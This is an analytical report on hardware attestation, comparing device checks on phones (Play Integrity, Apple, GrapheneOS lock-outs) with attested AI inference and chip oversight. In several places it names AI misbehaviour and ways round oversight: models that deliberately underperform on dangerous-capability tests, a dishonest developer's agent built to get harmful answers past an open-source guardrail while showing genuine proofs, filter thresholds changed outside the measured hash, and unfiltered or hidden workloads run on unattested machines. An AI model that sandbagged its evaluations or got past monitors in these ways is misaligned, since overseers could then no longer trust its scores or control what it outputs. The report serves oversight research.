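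Jin and colleagues simulated cheating by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100. The check caught every case. Running inside the enclave added 34% to the delay on average, with individual steps 25% to 38% slower. Writing a response, for example, took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Signing took another tenth of a second. The enclave keeps everything in memory and so needs a larger server, which cost 18.5 times as much per hour, but the difference was only about 18 cents an hour, or $1,600 a year.

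The researchers warn against reading or advertising this as proof of safety, partly because guardrails make mistakes. In their test, the content filter Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe messages, and 59% of the messages it flagged were unsafe. Given a batch that included 100 unsafe messages, it would catch 54, wrongly flag about 38 harmless ones, and miss 46, all of which would carry a valid proof.

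The other reason is that the developer may be the adversary. Because the guardrail has to be open source, a dishonest developer can study it and design an agent that gets harmful answers past it. Jin and colleagues describe a financial news agent that misleads its users while showing them a genuine proof each time. The agent might also exploit a bug in the surrounding program to avoid the guardrail altogether. Jin and colleagues recommend that users insist on guardrails the research community considers the best available, which replaces the problem of checking one bot with the problem of agreeing on a standard.

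The experiment also shows how narrow an attested claim can be, because the signed document covered the program that called the models but not the models themselves. The enclave reached both the agent's language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard over the internet. A user learned that the program had requested GPT-5.1 but had to trust the companies in between to supply it.

Attested test scores have a similar limit. Schnabl and colleagues cite evidence that models can deliberately underperform on tests for dangerous abilities. A TEE would still sign the low score. The signature shows that this model got this result on this test, but someone still has to judge whether the test measures dangerous abilities.

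Even when attestation confirms that the approved software is running, users need to know what that software does. Private Processing offers optional web searches, in which the model writes a query based on the user's request. The virtual machine sends the query unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Meta limits queries to 100 characters and five per prompt, doesn't attach the user's identity, and lets users see the queries or turn the feature off. The attestation report is valid even when the software sends a query, because the approved software is designed to do so.

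### Settings outside the hash

A measurement covers only what the hardware hashes. If something else can change how the system behaves, the report can be genuine even when the system does something the checker would not have approved.

The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed WhatsApp's system in 2025, before its launch, and found 28 problems, eight of them severe, according to its report *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025). The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that two of the problems were gaps in the measurement. The system loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its hash, and a malicious insider at Meta could have used them to run extra code that recorded every message. The measurement also left out data that tells the operating system what hardware is present, and a dishonest host could have used this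 to read the protected memory. In both cases, users' apps would have accepted the attestation report.

The system's checks on attestation reports were also flawed. The reports contained no nonce, so an attacker who had broken into one TEE once could have kept presenting its old report from a fake server. The system also accepted the version number supplied by the firmware instead of the one in AMD's certificate. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, the reports were not tied to processors under Meta's control, and the system did not at first check the NVIDIA GPUs.

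Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems completely and four partly. It left eight minor ones unfixed and published its reasons. It now restricts the settings, checks the hardware data at startup, includes a nonce in every report and logs the identities of its authorised machines. A second review, NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), took another 115 person-days. According to heise online, both reviews concluded that the system's security still depends on trust. Meta treats collusion between the company and its hardware suppliers as out of scope.

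Trail of Bits regards these as implementation mistakes, not flaws in the idea of a TEE, and expects other teams to repeat them. Most worrying for an auditor, the reports showed no sign of trouble. Reviewers found the gaps by examining the system itself over weeks, and checking signatures could not have revealed them.

Safety filters are especially exposed to this kind of gap because small settings control them. Suppose a filter rates each request from 0 to 1 for danger and blocks anything above 0.8, and the server reads the 0.8 from a file after startup. An operator can turn the filter off by changing the 0.8 to 1, since no rating can exceed 1, and the software's hash stays the same. Gloria Z says the measurement has to cover feature flags, environment variables and startup options. Tinfoil puts a commitment to the settings file into the measured startup command. The first program to run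 then enforces those settings and adds the GPUs' attestation results to the signed report.

A scheme that hashes a model must also fix the order and arrangement of the model's numbers. Otherwise, two models that behave differently could share a hash.

### From one server to a data centre

Even if the measurement is complete, the filter is good and the server's report is true, the auditor has learned about only one virtual machine. Gloria Z points out that the same physical computer could start a second virtual machine with a different model and no filter. Neither virtual machine can detect the other, because the technology is designed to isolate them. She calls this "the gaping hole" in the plan.

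A WhatsApp user wants the privacy rule enforced, and the app enforces it by refusing to send anything to a server that fails the attestation check. Unapproved servers elsewhere in the building don't affect that user. They do matter to an auditor who wants every request filtered, because they could run an unfiltered service. Neither the operator nor the customers of that service would want to enforce the filter, so the customers' software would not request an attestation report.

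The natural remedy is compute accounting, which would show that a site has no undeclared capacity, but it must be stricter here than for training. A forbidden training run needs a great deal of computing, so a small amount of unaccounted-for capacity may be tolerable. Running a finished model needs much less. In the Attestable Audits experiment, one GPU running an 8-billion-parameter model produced 202 tokens a second, or about 17 million a day. Larger models need more chips, but an operator could still serve a small group of favoured customers from a tiny fraction of a large site.

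Gloria Z suggests requiring every chip in the building to attest, and adding the power monitoring, network metering and random re-execution that researchers have proposed for training. An auditor could also ask a GPU to quickly compute something that requires the declared model to be in its memory. An operator would have to keep any false claims consistent with all of these checks. She also notes that detailed measurements of chip activity can leak information about users' data, so closer monitoring can weaken the privacy that made the approach attractive.

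Under a treaty, the adversary could be a state with influence over the chip maker, not just a cloud operator cutting corners. Gloria Z thinks the biggest obstacle is the difficulty of inspecting the hardware, because an auditor who can't inspect it has only transferred trust from the operator to the manufacturer.

### What companies offer in 2026

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI models in use, on the same four-point scale as the earlier survey of hardware mechanisms. The ratings are based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, dated 22 May 2026. Ansari rates 15 as currently deployable, but these are mostly measures such as usage records, access controls and rate limits, and the forms of technical proof are less ready.

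| Mechanism | Rating | What the four vendors offered |
|---|---|---|
| Attested inference in a TEE | Near-term | Google and Amazon rent out TEEs, but no vendor attested its own model service |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each output | Requires R&D | Nothing |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an output | Requires R&D | Nothing |
| Signed tool calls and reasoning | Currently deployable | Anthropic and Google sign some intermediate steps |
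| Reports of capability tests | Currently deployable | Amazon, OpenAI and Google report results, and none signs them |

The signatures on intermediate steps only let the provider confirm that the text came from its own system and that nobody altered it. They aren't attestation, because they don't measure any software or show an outsider which model produced the text. The unsigned test reports also depend on the honesty of whoever ran the test. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation platform to close on 30 November.

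Ansari argues that product decisions, not missing technology, are holding back attested inference, and that vendors could comply with a legal mandate within two to three years. WhatsApp's system, which the survey's evidence doesn't include, supports this because it already runs language models on confidential GPUs for a consumer product. A frontier model spread over many GPUs is a larger job. The ratings describe what is on the market, not how well it would withstand an adversary. When Ansari tested the 20 mechanisms against different adversaries, none was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms and gave the same rating to five, so the ratings are reasonably consistent but still a matter of judgement.

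### What the law requires

The EU AI Act does not require hardware attestation for training or deployment. Its 10^25 threshold counts only training computation, and Ansari finds that it attaches no obligation to the computing used to run a model. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, but it doesn't prescribe attestation. The EU's Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, and the European Commission says its Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to those providers. The chairs who led the drafting of that chapter call the Code voluntary in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, so a company could show compliance in another way.

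An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a framework, voluntary for companies, under which the US government reviews frontier models. The framework was still unpublished on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, posted a coalition letter asking President Trump to release it. Outsiders therefore could not tell what technical evidence, if any, it called for.

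The White House's 29 September accord with AI companies is also voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Those auditors could ask for attestation reports, but neither the AI Act nor the accord legally requires companies to provide them.

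## How far the two uses share hardware and companies

Some companies are involved in both uses of attestation. Google grades Android phones for app developers and rents out servers that can attest to their software. Apple vouches for iPhones and runs its own AI servers.

Web access and AI oversight could share technical standards, such as a signature format, or suppliers that sell parts or services to both. They could also rely on the same root keys, so whoever controlled a key could vouch for both phones and AI servers. Or one body could set the policy for both and decide which machines pass. Shared standards and suppliers are loose ties, since two systems can have them in common without holding each other's keys. A common root key or policy would be a much closer tie.

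### The layers side by side

| Layer | Android phone | iPhone | Intel or AMD server | NVIDIA AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Processor with a secure world, or a separate security chip | Apple processor with a Secure Enclave | Intel processor with TDX, or AMD processor with SEV-SNP | GPU with a confidential mode |
| Certifying key | Google's root, above certificates that the manufacturer installs | Apple's | Intel's or AMD's | NVIDIA's |
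| Firmware | The phone maker's, on a device that Google certifies | Apple's | The chip maker's, plus the cloud provider's on the host | NVIDIA's |
| Verifier | Google for Play Integrity, or the app's own server | The app's own server for App Attest, Apple for Private Access Tokens | Intel's service, the cloud provider or the customer | NVIDIA's service, or the customer using NVIDIA's published values |
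| Policy | Google defines the labels, and each app chooses which to accept | Apple decides which devices qualify, and each app or site decides what follows | Whoever is about to send the data | Whoever is about to send the data |

No company in the table certifies both a phone and a server chip. Controlling NVIDIA's key would not help anyone imitate an iPhone, and a report from an AMD processor does not use Google's labels for phones.

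Google and Apple also use their own hardware in servers. Google designs AI chips called TPUs and puts a security chip called Titan in its servers. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes the company's enclaves as isolating customers' work even from Google's own administrators. Apple builds servers around its own processors, but only to run its own features. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found no interface through which other developers could use these servers. Neither company controls the keys in chips from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, so neither could vouch for a developer that trains its models on those chips.

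### Standards and suppliers

Both uses depend on the same hashes, nonces and certificate chains, and the IETF's terms, such as attester and verifier, apply to phones as well as servers. Apple and Google also use blind signatures, the technique behind Private Access Tokens on websites, to admit phones to AI servers without identifying the owner. There is less agreement on how to publish the measurements a verifier should expect. The IETF's format for them was still a draft in December 2025, and few vendors were publishing any, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

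AI chips gained protected areas years after phones did. Apple put the Secure Enclave in the iPhone in 2013. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) pointed out that enclaves existed only on general-purpose hardware, and urged industry and universities to develop security features for AI chips. NVIDIA's first GPU with a confidential mode, the H100, shipped in 2023.

Several suppliers serve both uses. Cloudflare and Fastly issue Private Access Tokens for websites. Fastly also runs the relay for WhatsApp's private AI service, Cloudflare keeps that service's log of approved software, and both companies run relays for Google's equivalent. This overlap matters most in designs that rely on two companies not sharing what they know with each other.

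### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the clearest example of one system combining both uses. It handles requests too demanding for the AI model on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024, describes servers with the same Secure Enclave and Secure Boot as an iPhone. The server proves to the phone which software it is running, and the phone proves to the server that it is allowed to connect.

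1. While building a server, Apple takes detailed images of its components, then seals it and switches on a tamper sensor. The finished server receives a certificate for keys held in its Secure Enclave.
2. The phone proves to Apple's Identity Service that it is eligible, and receives a long-lived token, blind-signed so that Apple cannot recognise it later.
3. The phone shows this token to a separate Apple service through another company's relay, which hides its internet address. The service limits how many requests the device can make and returns a batch of one-time tokens, also blind-signed.
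4. When the user asks for something, the phone obtains a short list of available servers. It checks their certificates and confirms that their attested measurements match a release in a public log.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it, and sends it through the relay with a one-time token.
6. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token. One of the servers decrypts the request, answers it and deletes the data.

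The server therefore reveals as much as it can about itself, including the hash of its software, while the phone reveals only that Apple considers it eligible. The phone's token works like a Private Access Token, except that Apple both checks the device and issues the token.

Dittmar and colleagues examined the phone's software and found that it follows this protocol, but that Apple's servers were less strict than Apple's documents describe. The servers accepted tokens issued to a different Mac, accepted the same "one-time" token between two and five times, and skipped the signature check on the long-lived token. None of these lapses let anyone in without a valid one-time token or showed a request to Apple's staff. Another finding bears more directly on privacy, because each one-time token carries a value that links it to the long-lived token, so the server handling a request could tell which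 requests came from the same device. This would not reveal whose device it was, and Apple sends the full set of linking values only to that server.

Outsiders can check the server's half better than they can check most cloud services. Apple promises to publish each software release within 90 days of logging it, and Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for running a release on an ordinary Mac. But the builds are not reproducible, so researchers who study the published program cannot show that it came from the published source code. They also cannot inspect how Apple builds and installs the machines, so they depend on audits for that. Apple (2026) published a report on its controls over that process for the year to April 2026.

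Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, tested whether a server could pass the phone's check and still keep users' data. They set up two small servers that imitated the attestation and log checks. Both servers passed and returned identical copies of 27 photographs, but one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data per picture, enough to reconstruct a small version of it. The experiment did not involve Apple's servers and is no evidence that Apple keeps anything. Someone would have to study Apple's published software to find such hidden behaviour in its system.

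The photographs in that experiment stand in for a feature called Apple Reference Image, which uses Private Cloud Compute in the opposite direction, with the attested server verifying evidence from a phone. An iPhone's camera sensor and Secure Enclave sign a photo, and the AI server checks those signatures before producing a certified picture.

### Apple's service on Google's machines

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, while keeping its own servers. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that in the Google-hosted version, Google's Titan chip secures each machine's startup, and Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs protect the data during processing.

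Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises that any component that could leak users' data will be attested by roots of trust from at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps a public-style, append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the service. The companies thus share chips and data centres, but Apple still controls policy, and its devices trust only software it has approved.

Requiring two roots makes forgery harder, but relying on more vendors also adds places where a fault can occur. Suppose each vendor independently has a 1% chance of having lost control of its key. A check that requires signatures from two vendors fails only if both have lost control of their keys, which has a 0.01% chance of happening. A system that needs all three of its vendors to be sound has an almost 3% chance of failing. Husain and Nguyen similarly note that the move to Google Cloud added independent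 roots, but also more firmware and supply chains that users have to trust.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google announced its own service in November 2025, with similar promises to users of its phones. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes front-end servers in AMD's confidential virtual machines and models running on TPUs, with Titan as the root of trust. Google's *Private AI Compute* advertises "one integrated Google tech stack".

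The phone's half resembles Apple's. According to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review by Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group (2025), the phone proves it is genuine with a certificate chain that its manufacturer installed and that leads back to Google's root certificate. This is the Android key attestation that apps can also use. A Google server checks the chain and signs a blinded token, and the phone then connects through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly. Anderson and colleagues warn that Google and a relay company acting together could still identify a user.

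An iPhone checks a server's measurements against a public log, while a phone using Google's service has a public key built in. Google's key store uses the matching private key only for servers that Borg Prime, Google's internal job-control system, has approved. Borg Prime checks the hardware reports, so the phone relies on Google's own assessment of its servers. Google publishes hashes of the server software, but when Anderson and colleagues finished their review, only Google and auditors it admitted could verify what was running. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

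Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, and that users' data would be exposed only if Google as an organisation chose to do so. They consider some version of that limit unavoidable. Methods that compute on encrypted data are millions to billions of times too demanding for modern AI, so whoever builds the hardware can always add a way to extract the data. The same reasoning applies to Apple's own servers.

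### Root keys and policy

Google's root key for Android phones serves both uses. It helps a banking app recognise a genuine phone, and Private AI Compute uses it to admit the same phone to an AI service. But the key certifies only the phone. The servers' reports rely on AMD's and Google's server hardware, so the phones and AI chips do not share a root. Apple comes closer to a shared root on its own servers, because it certifies both the user's device and the server.

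Apple decides which phones may connect to its AI service and which server software those phones accept, and Google makes both decisions for its own service. Neither company, nor any regulator, decides anything about OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers. The two uses are most closely tied within Apple's and Google's own products. Regulators' checks on AI developers are still proposals, with no common key or rule-setter.

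### What still separates them

A private AI service sits somewhere between a website's check on a phone and a regulator's check on a developer.

| | A website checks a phone | A customer's phone checks an AI service | A regulator checks an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A fraudster | A rogue employee, a hacker or the operator | The developer, or a state |
| Owner of the machine | The visitor | The service or its cloud provider | The developer, its cloud provider or a state |
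| Number of machines | Billions | The servers behind that service | Every AI chip the developer can use |
| Cost of one false report | A fake account or a stolen payment | Some users' requests | One hidden chip |
| Who can refuse | The visitor, who may lose access | The customer, by withholding the data | The developer, as long as no law requires a report |

The number of devices affects how much harm false reports can do. Suppose one report in 10,000 is false. Among a billion phones, that would be 100,000 phones available for fraud. At a site with 100,000 AI chips, it would be ten chips, which would need more than three years to perform 10^24 operations at 10^15 operations a second each. A regulator looking for large training runs could tolerate that, but one looking for an unfiltered chatbot could not.

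Apple's defence against a compromised server doesn't carry over to oversight either. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might break into a few machines, so it prevents anyone from steering a chosen person's requests to them. The attacker would see only a small, random share of requests. A developer hiding a training run, however, can pick the compromised machine and send its own work there. Petrie and colleagues intended FlexHEG for commitments between states, where the owner of the chips may also have an intelligence service to help break into them.

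A web service can deny access to a customer's phone that doesn't provide attestation, but a regulator has nothing to withhold from a developer that already has its chips. The regulator therefore needs a law, a treaty or control over the supply of new chips.

### The comparison with Apple's enclaves

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) cites Apple's Secure Enclave and NVIDIA's H100 as precedents for monitoring AI through hardware, but cautions that such monitoring is unproven at scale and may not withstand well-resourced attackers.

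The comparison supports the claim that hardware attestation for AI oversight is feasible. Apple has shown that a company can put a protected key store in a mass-market chip and run a service that depends on it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute strengthens the precedent because it uses the same technology in servers that run language models.

It gives much less support to the idea that hardware could monitor training. A Secure Enclave does not count the main processor's operations or record what they were for. A device's owner usually wants the enclave to work, whereas a developer evading a limit wants the monitor to fail. AI chips also produce far more heat than ordinary hardware, so O'Gara and colleagues expect a tamper-resistant enclosure to need substantial work. They add that existing protections would become a more attractive target once governments relied on them to verify AI development.

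None of the governance proposals discussed so far, from Shavit's chip logs to FlexHEG, calls for merging AI attestation with the checks that websites run on phones, and neither Apple nor Google presents its private AI service as a tool for regulators. Such a proposal may exist elsewhere, but a merged system would have to reconcile opposite aims. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes hardware that would attest to who is running what, where and how much, whereas Apple and Google have worked hard to keep identity out of a phone's proof.

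## Whether shared attestation concentrates control

Critics of phone attestation and sceptics of attested AI chips both fear that a few companies and governments will decide which machines everyone else may use. The argument that the two uses together would cause this has five steps.

1. Whoever certifies the keys or sets the policy decides which machines count as genuine.
2. Only a few bodies do either.
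3. Services adopt those bodies' verdicts by default.
4. Power that a body gains in one use of attestation carries over into the other.
5. Nothing adequate restrains the bodies that hold this power.

The evidence from phones supports the claims about who decides and about defaults, and the chip market supports the claim that few bodies decide. The claim that power carries over is the weakest because, unlike the others, it rests on prediction rather than cases.

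### Keys and policy

GrapheneOS, a security-focused variant of Android, shows that certifying hardware and setting policy are separate powers. Play Integrity does not give GrapheneOS phones its device label, but developers can identify them with Android's basic hardware attestation, and GrapheneOS publishes instructions for those who want to accept them.

1. The app asks the phone's protected hardware to create a key and attest it.
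2. The hardware returns a chain of certificates that leads to Google's root key. The certificates name the app and its version, the age of the operating system's security patches, and the state in which the phone started.
3. The developer's server checks the chain and consults Google's list of revoked keys.
4. The server reads the startup state. "Verified" means that the phone maker's own key signed the operating system, and "SelfSigned" means that some other key did.
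5. If the state is "SelfSigned", the server looks for that key's fingerprint on a list that GrapheneOS publishes, with one entry for each phone model. If it finds a match, it admits the phone.

The same phone therefore gets opposite results from two policies.

| Question about a GrapheneOS phone | Play Integrity's device label | Android attestation, with GrapheneOS's keys allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Did genuine hardware sign the report? | Yes | Yes |
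| Is the bootloader locked? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the system come from a manufacturer that Google certified? | No | Not asked |
| Is the system's signing key on the developer's list? | Not asked | Yes |
| Result | No label | Accepted |

Both checks use the same chip and the same Google root key, so the exclusion comes from the policy, not the mechanism. The root key still gives Google some power, because Google provisions the attestation keys in Android phones and publishes the revocation list that developers are supposed to consult. A service can reduce its dependence on both by remembering a phone's key and recognising that phone later, which GrapheneOS calls pinning. On an iPhone, control of the root key can't be separated from control of the operating system, because Apple holds the key and makes the only operating system the phone will run.

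Google has defended its policy on grounds of security and the work of certifying other systems. In July 2024 Shawn Willden, who works on Android's hardware-backed security, told GrapheneOS's community manager, "If it's not an official OS, we have to assume it's bad." According to Android Authority's *Sorry, custom ROM fans* (2024), he added that his team and some of Google's managers liked the idea of certifying other systems, but that too few people used them to justify the work.

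An operating system can deceive every app that runs on it, so it is sensible to assume the worst about an unknown one. But a phone's hardware can identify GrapheneOS by its key. The cost of running a certification programme for a small number of users explains the exclusion better, and is an ordinary business reason. The number is small partly because of the policy, though, since few people will choose a system that can't run their banking app.

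GrapheneOS also denies that Google's label reflects how secure a phone is. It says that some cheap phones shipped with broken hardware attestation and that Play Integrity passes them anyway. In Android Authority's *Custom ROMs have had just about enough of being Android's second-class citizens* (2024), the project complains that manufacturers routinely ignore the compatibility rules behind certification. GrapheneOS is an interested party, but Google's own definitions support its general point, because a phone on Android 12 can get the top label years after its last patch.

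### How few bodies decide

Google and Apple certify nearly all phones. Google can also redefine its labels for every app at once, as it did in May 2025. By default, it limits an app to 10,000 verdict requests a day, and only developers who publish on Google Play can ask for more.

The market for AI chips is at least as narrow. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that a few companies dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the making of lithography machines used in fabrication. They give this as one reason governments could regulate AI through its hardware. The finished chips are also concentrated geographically. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters and China about 15%. Only 30 countries host public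 cloud regions with GPUs.

Attestation did not cause any of this, but it could extend the chip maker's power beyond the sale. An ordinary chip works for whoever has it. If regulators or cloud customers accept only chips with a valid report, the owner needs the maker's certificate for as long as the chip is in use, and the maker can revoke it. Governments can also press the maker to do so. NVIDIA and AMD are both American, so the US government, which already controls their exports, could try to compel either of them.

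The Cyberspace Administration of China raised this concern in July 2025, when it summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator asked the company to explain alleged backdoors and cited calls in the US Congress for chips that could report their location. NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoor that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a company blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building in kill switches. He compared them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip designed to give the US government access.

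The Chinese regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. But a customer who can't inspect a chip has to take the maker's word that it has no backdoor, and a maker subject to a rival government's laws can't promise what that government will require next year.

Members of both chambers of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act that May. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days from the bill's passage to require that advanced chips under export control carry a way to verify their location. Exporters would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place. The bill was meant to stop smuggling, which is a real problem. Gomes cites a 2025 US case in which a network used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips.

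One way to verify a chip's location is to use the same kind of key as attestation. A server whose position is known sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the signed reply 10 milliseconds after sending the challenge, the signal travelled at most about 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. The signature prevents the operator from having a different chip answer. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may have delayed it.

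Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built location software that used timing in this way and drew on its GPUs' confidential computing features. Customers could choose whether to install it. The confidential computing features, sold to protect customers' data from cloud operators, could also help locate those customers' chips.

The two fields differ in who would hold the power. Google both certifies Android hardware and defines the labels. For exported AI chips, a company would hold the keys and a government would write the rule, so the company's good intentions alone would not determine how that power is used.

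### When a service takes the verdict as given

Google says that Play Integrity blocks nobody and that developers decide how to use it. Volkswagen's app is a test case for that defence. In 2026, owners who ran GrapheneOS, LineageOS or /e/OS, all variants of Android, found that they could no longer use the app to check their car's remaining range, book a service appointment or control charging. *Volkswagen blocks custom Android ROM users from VW application* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a heise report that Volkswagen had changed its servers to admit only phones with Google's Play services preinstalled.

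Volkswagen's support staff told customers that the app relied on "security-relevant system components and certified Android standards", according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026). The company told heise that it was looking into the problem but owners shouldn't expect access to return soon.

Hyundai and Kia made the opposite choice. CyberInsider reported that, according to GrapheneOS, both carmakers had added support for it months earlier by recognising its phones through hardware attestation. Google is therefore right that the decision belongs to the developer, but supporting GrapheneOS costs more than accepting Google's label. Suppose a carmaker's app has a million users and 500 of them run GrapheneOS. If supporting them takes €10,000 of a programmer's time, each of those customers costs €20, and someone has to add new fingerprints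 to the list whenever GrapheneOS supports another phone. Accepting Google's label costs almost nothing extra and looks like standard practice, so a company can exclude these users without intending to.

Google also applies the verdict to its own services. In 2024 it used Play Integrity to stop people on unofficial systems from sending messages over RCS, the successor to SMS. Google said it did this to prevent spam.

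The stakes are higher in public services because citizens can't switch to a competing government. The Android app for the EU's Digital Identity Wallet, which is meant to hold official documents, enforced Play Integrity. In February 2025, users asked its developers to remove the requirement, according to Consumer Rights Wiki. They reported that it excluded GrapheneOS, LineageOS, phones with unlocked bootloaders, and older devices. The dispute continued into July 2026, when *European digital ID wallets are a gift to Google and Apple* (Holwerda, 2026) quoted an article by Danny Lämmerhirt of the Dutch organisation Waag, who argued that wallets built on Google's and Apple's checks would make European society dependent on private companies.

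The same argument arose over the EU's age-verification app, but the outcome was different. In July 2025 a Reddit user noticed a disclaimer in the project's documentation that future versions would check the app and the device with Play Integrity and Apple's equivalent, Biometric Update reported. Scytales, the company developing the app, responded that its integrity checks would not depend on Google or Apple. The project's maintainers described Play Integrity as only one possible method, according to PPC Land. They then replaced the reference to it with one to MASVS, a general security standard for mobile apps, heise online's *Too much Google* reported.

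Critics thought the change inadequate and wanted the documentation to rule out Play Integrity explicitly. They had a point, because the project supplies a template that France, Spain, Italy, Denmark and Greece were to test first and can each adapt into a national app. A national agency that follows the general standard may still choose Google's check as the easiest way to meet it. However, the episode shows that a developer can drop a default with little effort if someone objects before the app is in wide use.

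People who were locked out, or who sympathise with them, collected most of these cases. The cases show that lock-outs happen and that a service can avoid them, but not how common they are.

There is less evidence of reliance on a default verifier in AI than on the web. Companies that rent GPU servers often rely on NVIDIA's verifier, but regulators have no default to adopt, and rivals in a treaty would not accept verification by each other's chip makers.

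### Does power carry over?

Control over phones could become control over AI developers, or the reverse, only if something connected the two. Shared root keys would be the most direct link, but phones and AI servers don't share root keys outside Apple's own AI service.

A second possible link is commercial pressure. Google makes the software on most phones and also runs data centres for AI, so it could, for example, make certified phones favour AI services that run on its own cloud. Competition authorities call this kind of conduct tying, and Google could do it with or without attestation. GrapheneOS's complaints about Google concern phones and apps, not AI servers.

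Attestation also tends to spread within a field, and the evidence for this is better. Google extended device checks from apps to a web challenge, and NVIDIA's confidential computing turned out to be useful for locating chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss hardware policies that range from mild to strong. The mild ones include having cloud providers report how much computing their customers use and tracking chips in an international registry. The strong ones include enforcing rules remotely through chips and requiring several parties' consent for a risky training run. Much of the same machinery could serve both kinds of policy, so a government that installed it for reporting could later be tempted to use it for enforcement. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these policies are desirable, and warn that badly scoped ones threaten privacy and could centralise power.

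None of this shows a transfer of control between phones and AI chips, but their separation depends on AI oversight staying inside data centres. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale and non-AI computing from any such oversight. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that a treaty could exempt the graphics chips in consumers' computers.

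Small models weaken the case for that exemption. Gomes notes that people already run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on ordinary computers. Undoing a model's safety training also takes very little computing. In an experiment Gomes cites, researchers did it through OpenAI's paid service with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. Gomes's list of countermeasures includes attested logs of training runs and limits on how much computation a chip can do without attestation.

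If a government applied such limits to laptops and phones, it would need attestation from devices that Google, Apple and PC makers already certify. One company's attestation result might then determine both whether a person could open a banking app and whether their computer could adapt an AI model. Gomes doesn't propose this, and names civil liberties as a problem that hardware governance has to solve, but it is the most plausible way for the two uses to merge. The claim that power over one use carries over to the other is wrong about present systems, but it would become much stronger if regulators tried to control models small enough to run at home.

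### What holds the certifiers back

In November 2026 GrapheneOS accused Google on X of asking phone makers whether they were working with the project, and of threatening them by citing the licence terms for Google's apps (Simons, 2026, *GrapheneOS claims Google is now waging war against it*). The project also said it expected Google to start locking the bootloaders of Pixel phones, which would prevent owners from installing another operating system. It blamed Google's business side and praised the engineers, who it said had repeatedly helped.

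The accusations came at an awkward time for GrapheneOS, which had long supported only Google's Pixels. A version of Motorola's Signature 27 with GrapheneOS would end that dependence, but Motorola also needs a licence for Google's apps on its other phones. *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives* (Rudra, 2026) also reports the project's complaint that Google reserves a growing number of Android features and updates for Pixels.

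GrapheneOS's accusation has not been independently confirmed, and the locked bootloaders are only a prediction. Simons asked Google and Motorola for comment, but neither had replied when the article appeared. TechSpot's *GrapheneOS accuses Google of pressuring phone makers to stay away* (2026) notes that the claims come from one side and that GrapheneOS hadn't publicly named the manufacturers. Google has lost court cases over agreements that restricted phone makers from shipping variants of Android, which makes the accusation easier to believe but doesn't prove it.

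If the accusations are true, the pressure works through contracts, and attestation makes losing a contract more damaging. A phone maker that gave up Google's licence would lose Google's apps in any case, but with Play Integrity the phone's owner can also lose apps from banks, carmakers and governments that have no contract with Google. If Google locked Pixel bootloaders, the open design of Android's hardware attestation would be little help on those phones, because nobody could install a different operating system for it to report.

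Competition law is the main restraint on Google here, and it is slow. In August 2024 GrapheneOS threatened to sue Google and its partners unless Play Integrity accepted its system, and said regulators were interested. In November 2026 GrapheneOS was asking supporters for introductions to prosecutors and regulators. Either the law is hard to apply to this kind of conduct or the case is weaker than the project believes. A ruling against the licence terms would not automatically change the labels, which apps adopt by choice.

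Customers can push back too. GrapheneOS asked Volkswagen owners to leave one-star reviews and demand compensation, and says that several apps have accepted its system after users requested it. Persuading services individually works, but users have to do it again for every new app.

For AI chips, the most effective restraint on control is a buyer's ability to refuse them. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 after questioning NVIDIA about it, and China has its own chip makers to support. A small country without a chip industry has much less to bargain with and may have to accept whatever conditions come with the chips it can get.

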